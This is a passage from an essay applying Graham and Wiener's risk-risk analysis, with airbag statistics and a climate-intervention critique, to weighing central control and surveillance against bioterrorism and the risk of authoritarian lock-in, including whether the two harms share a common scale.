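Doctors and safety regulators have long had to deal with remedies that cause harm of their own. In *Risk versus Risk*, Graham and Wiener collected cases in which a measure against one danger created another, such as air pollution controls that produce hazardous solid waste. Their method, risk-risk analysis, compares the fall in the "target risk" with any rise in "countervailing risks".

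A verdict on central control in general would miss important differences, as would a verdict on airbags in general. Wiener (1998), in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, cites official American figures showing that driver's-side airbags had saved 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers, or about 79 people saved for each one killed. Passenger-side airbags had saved 164 people and killed 32 children, or only about five saved for each one killed.

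Weaker airbags would kill fewer children but save fewer adults. Graham and Wiener represent choices like this as points on a "risk protection frontier", a curve that shows how much protection against one risk a society can get at each level of protection against the other. A smarter airbag could save more adults and kill fewer children. They call this "risk-superior" because it moves the whole curve outward. In the model of central control, changing c moves a society along its curve, while an effective safeguard moves the curve outward.

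Wiener would maximise the difference between the risk removed and the risk created, while allowing for the cost of the analysis. He rejects both "do no harm" and "ignore side effects" as rules. Applied to lock-in, "do no harm" would rule out even background checks for laboratory staff, because they add some risk of it. Somebody who ignored side effects could defend a camera in every bedroom.

Wiener also explains why institutions tend to neglect the harm they cause. Different agencies look after different risks, some interest groups are louder than others, and studying side effects takes time and money. An agency responsible for stopping bioterrorism would be blamed for an attack, but probably not for a dictatorship that used its records 30 years later. Wiener points out that one able decision-maker who felt all the consequences could presumably make a sound judgement. But an official with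 authority over both risks would hold the kind of power that people fear. A body that could only publish its comparison of the risks would be safer, although governments could ignore it.

The risks of airbags are also much easier to study than the risk of tyranny. Regulators could count the people airbags killed, see that too many were children, and change the design. A government cannot set up 100 world authorities and count how many become permanent dictatorships. Risk-risk analysis can still make people look for the countervailing risk, but their estimate of it will be a judgement, and officials who want a particular policy can choose a figure that supports it.

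*Reconstructing Risk–Risk Analysis to Support Effective Governance of High-Risk Climate Interventions* criticises how risk-risk analysis is applied to reflecting sunlight to cool the Earth. The paper argues that the leading proposal leaves ethical questions unresolved, plays down how different responses affect one another, and ignores other exceptional responses, and that this is likely to lead to too much reliance on reflecting sunlight. Somebody who compared universal surveillance only with unrestrained bioterrorism could make the same mistake and choose surveillance without considering air filters or faster vaccines. This is a good reason to compare more options, but doing so would still be a form of risk-risk analysis.

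### Whether the two harms share a scale

A deeper objection is that deaths in a plague and the loss of political freedom can't be measured in a common unit. The Delphi scale seems open to this objection because it puts authoritarian lock-in beside a million deaths. If the objection is right, a and b in the model are meaningless, and so is the claim that one risk is larger.

Caplan, in Bostrom and Cirkovic, replies to people who take asteroids more seriously than tyranny because scientists can measure asteroids better. He asks whether a scientist should prefer to lose one point of IQ or his "creative spark". Creativity is much harder to measure than IQ, but losing it would probably be worse. The example shows that people can compare some well-measured harms with badly measured ones, but not that they can always do so.

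One way to test for the deeper problem is to improve one option slightly. Suppose someone cannot say which is worse, a plague that kills a billion people and leaves the survivors free, or a comfortable dictatorship that lasts for 1,000 years. If he considers them exactly equal, then a plague that kills 1,000 fewer people should be clearly better than the dictatorship. Most people would probably still be unable to say. If so, they do not consider the two harms equal, and giving each a single precise number misrepresents what they think.

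Wiener calls comparing risks an inescapable feature of risk management. He is right in the sense that a government makes a choice whether it adopts surveillance or rejects it, even if it never writes down an exchange rate between lives and liberty. But making that choice does not prove that the government had such a rate. A person who has to choose between two careers, for example, may pick one without believing that it is better.

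A range of exchange rates reflects disagreement about values better than a single rate does. Suppose that reasonable people's estimates run from lock-in being as bad as a catastrophic plague to its being 100 times as bad. A surveillance system that cuts the chance of such a plague by 2 percentage points and raises the chance of lock-in by half a point is worthwhile only if lock-in is less than four times as bad, so these people would disagree about whether to build it. Air filters that cut the chance of the plague by 1 point without affecting lock-in are worthwhile at every rate in the range, provided they are cheap enough. Using a range identifies measures that people can support without agreeing about values, but it cannot settle the choice when every available measure makes one of the risks worse.

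Joint management sets a limit on each risk instead. A government could refuse any measure that pushed the chance of either disaster above 1% a century. It could apply that rule without an exchange rate, but it would need at least a rough one to justify setting both limits at 1%, or to decide which to relax if it could not meet both. The limits would also be hard to apply as probabilities, because Caplan's estimate runs from 0.1% to 25% depending on how many countries survive. Limits on things people can observe would work better. An inspector can check whether a legislature can still switch off a surveillance system, and how many laboratories can make a dangerous virus, even if nobody knows how likely either disaster is.
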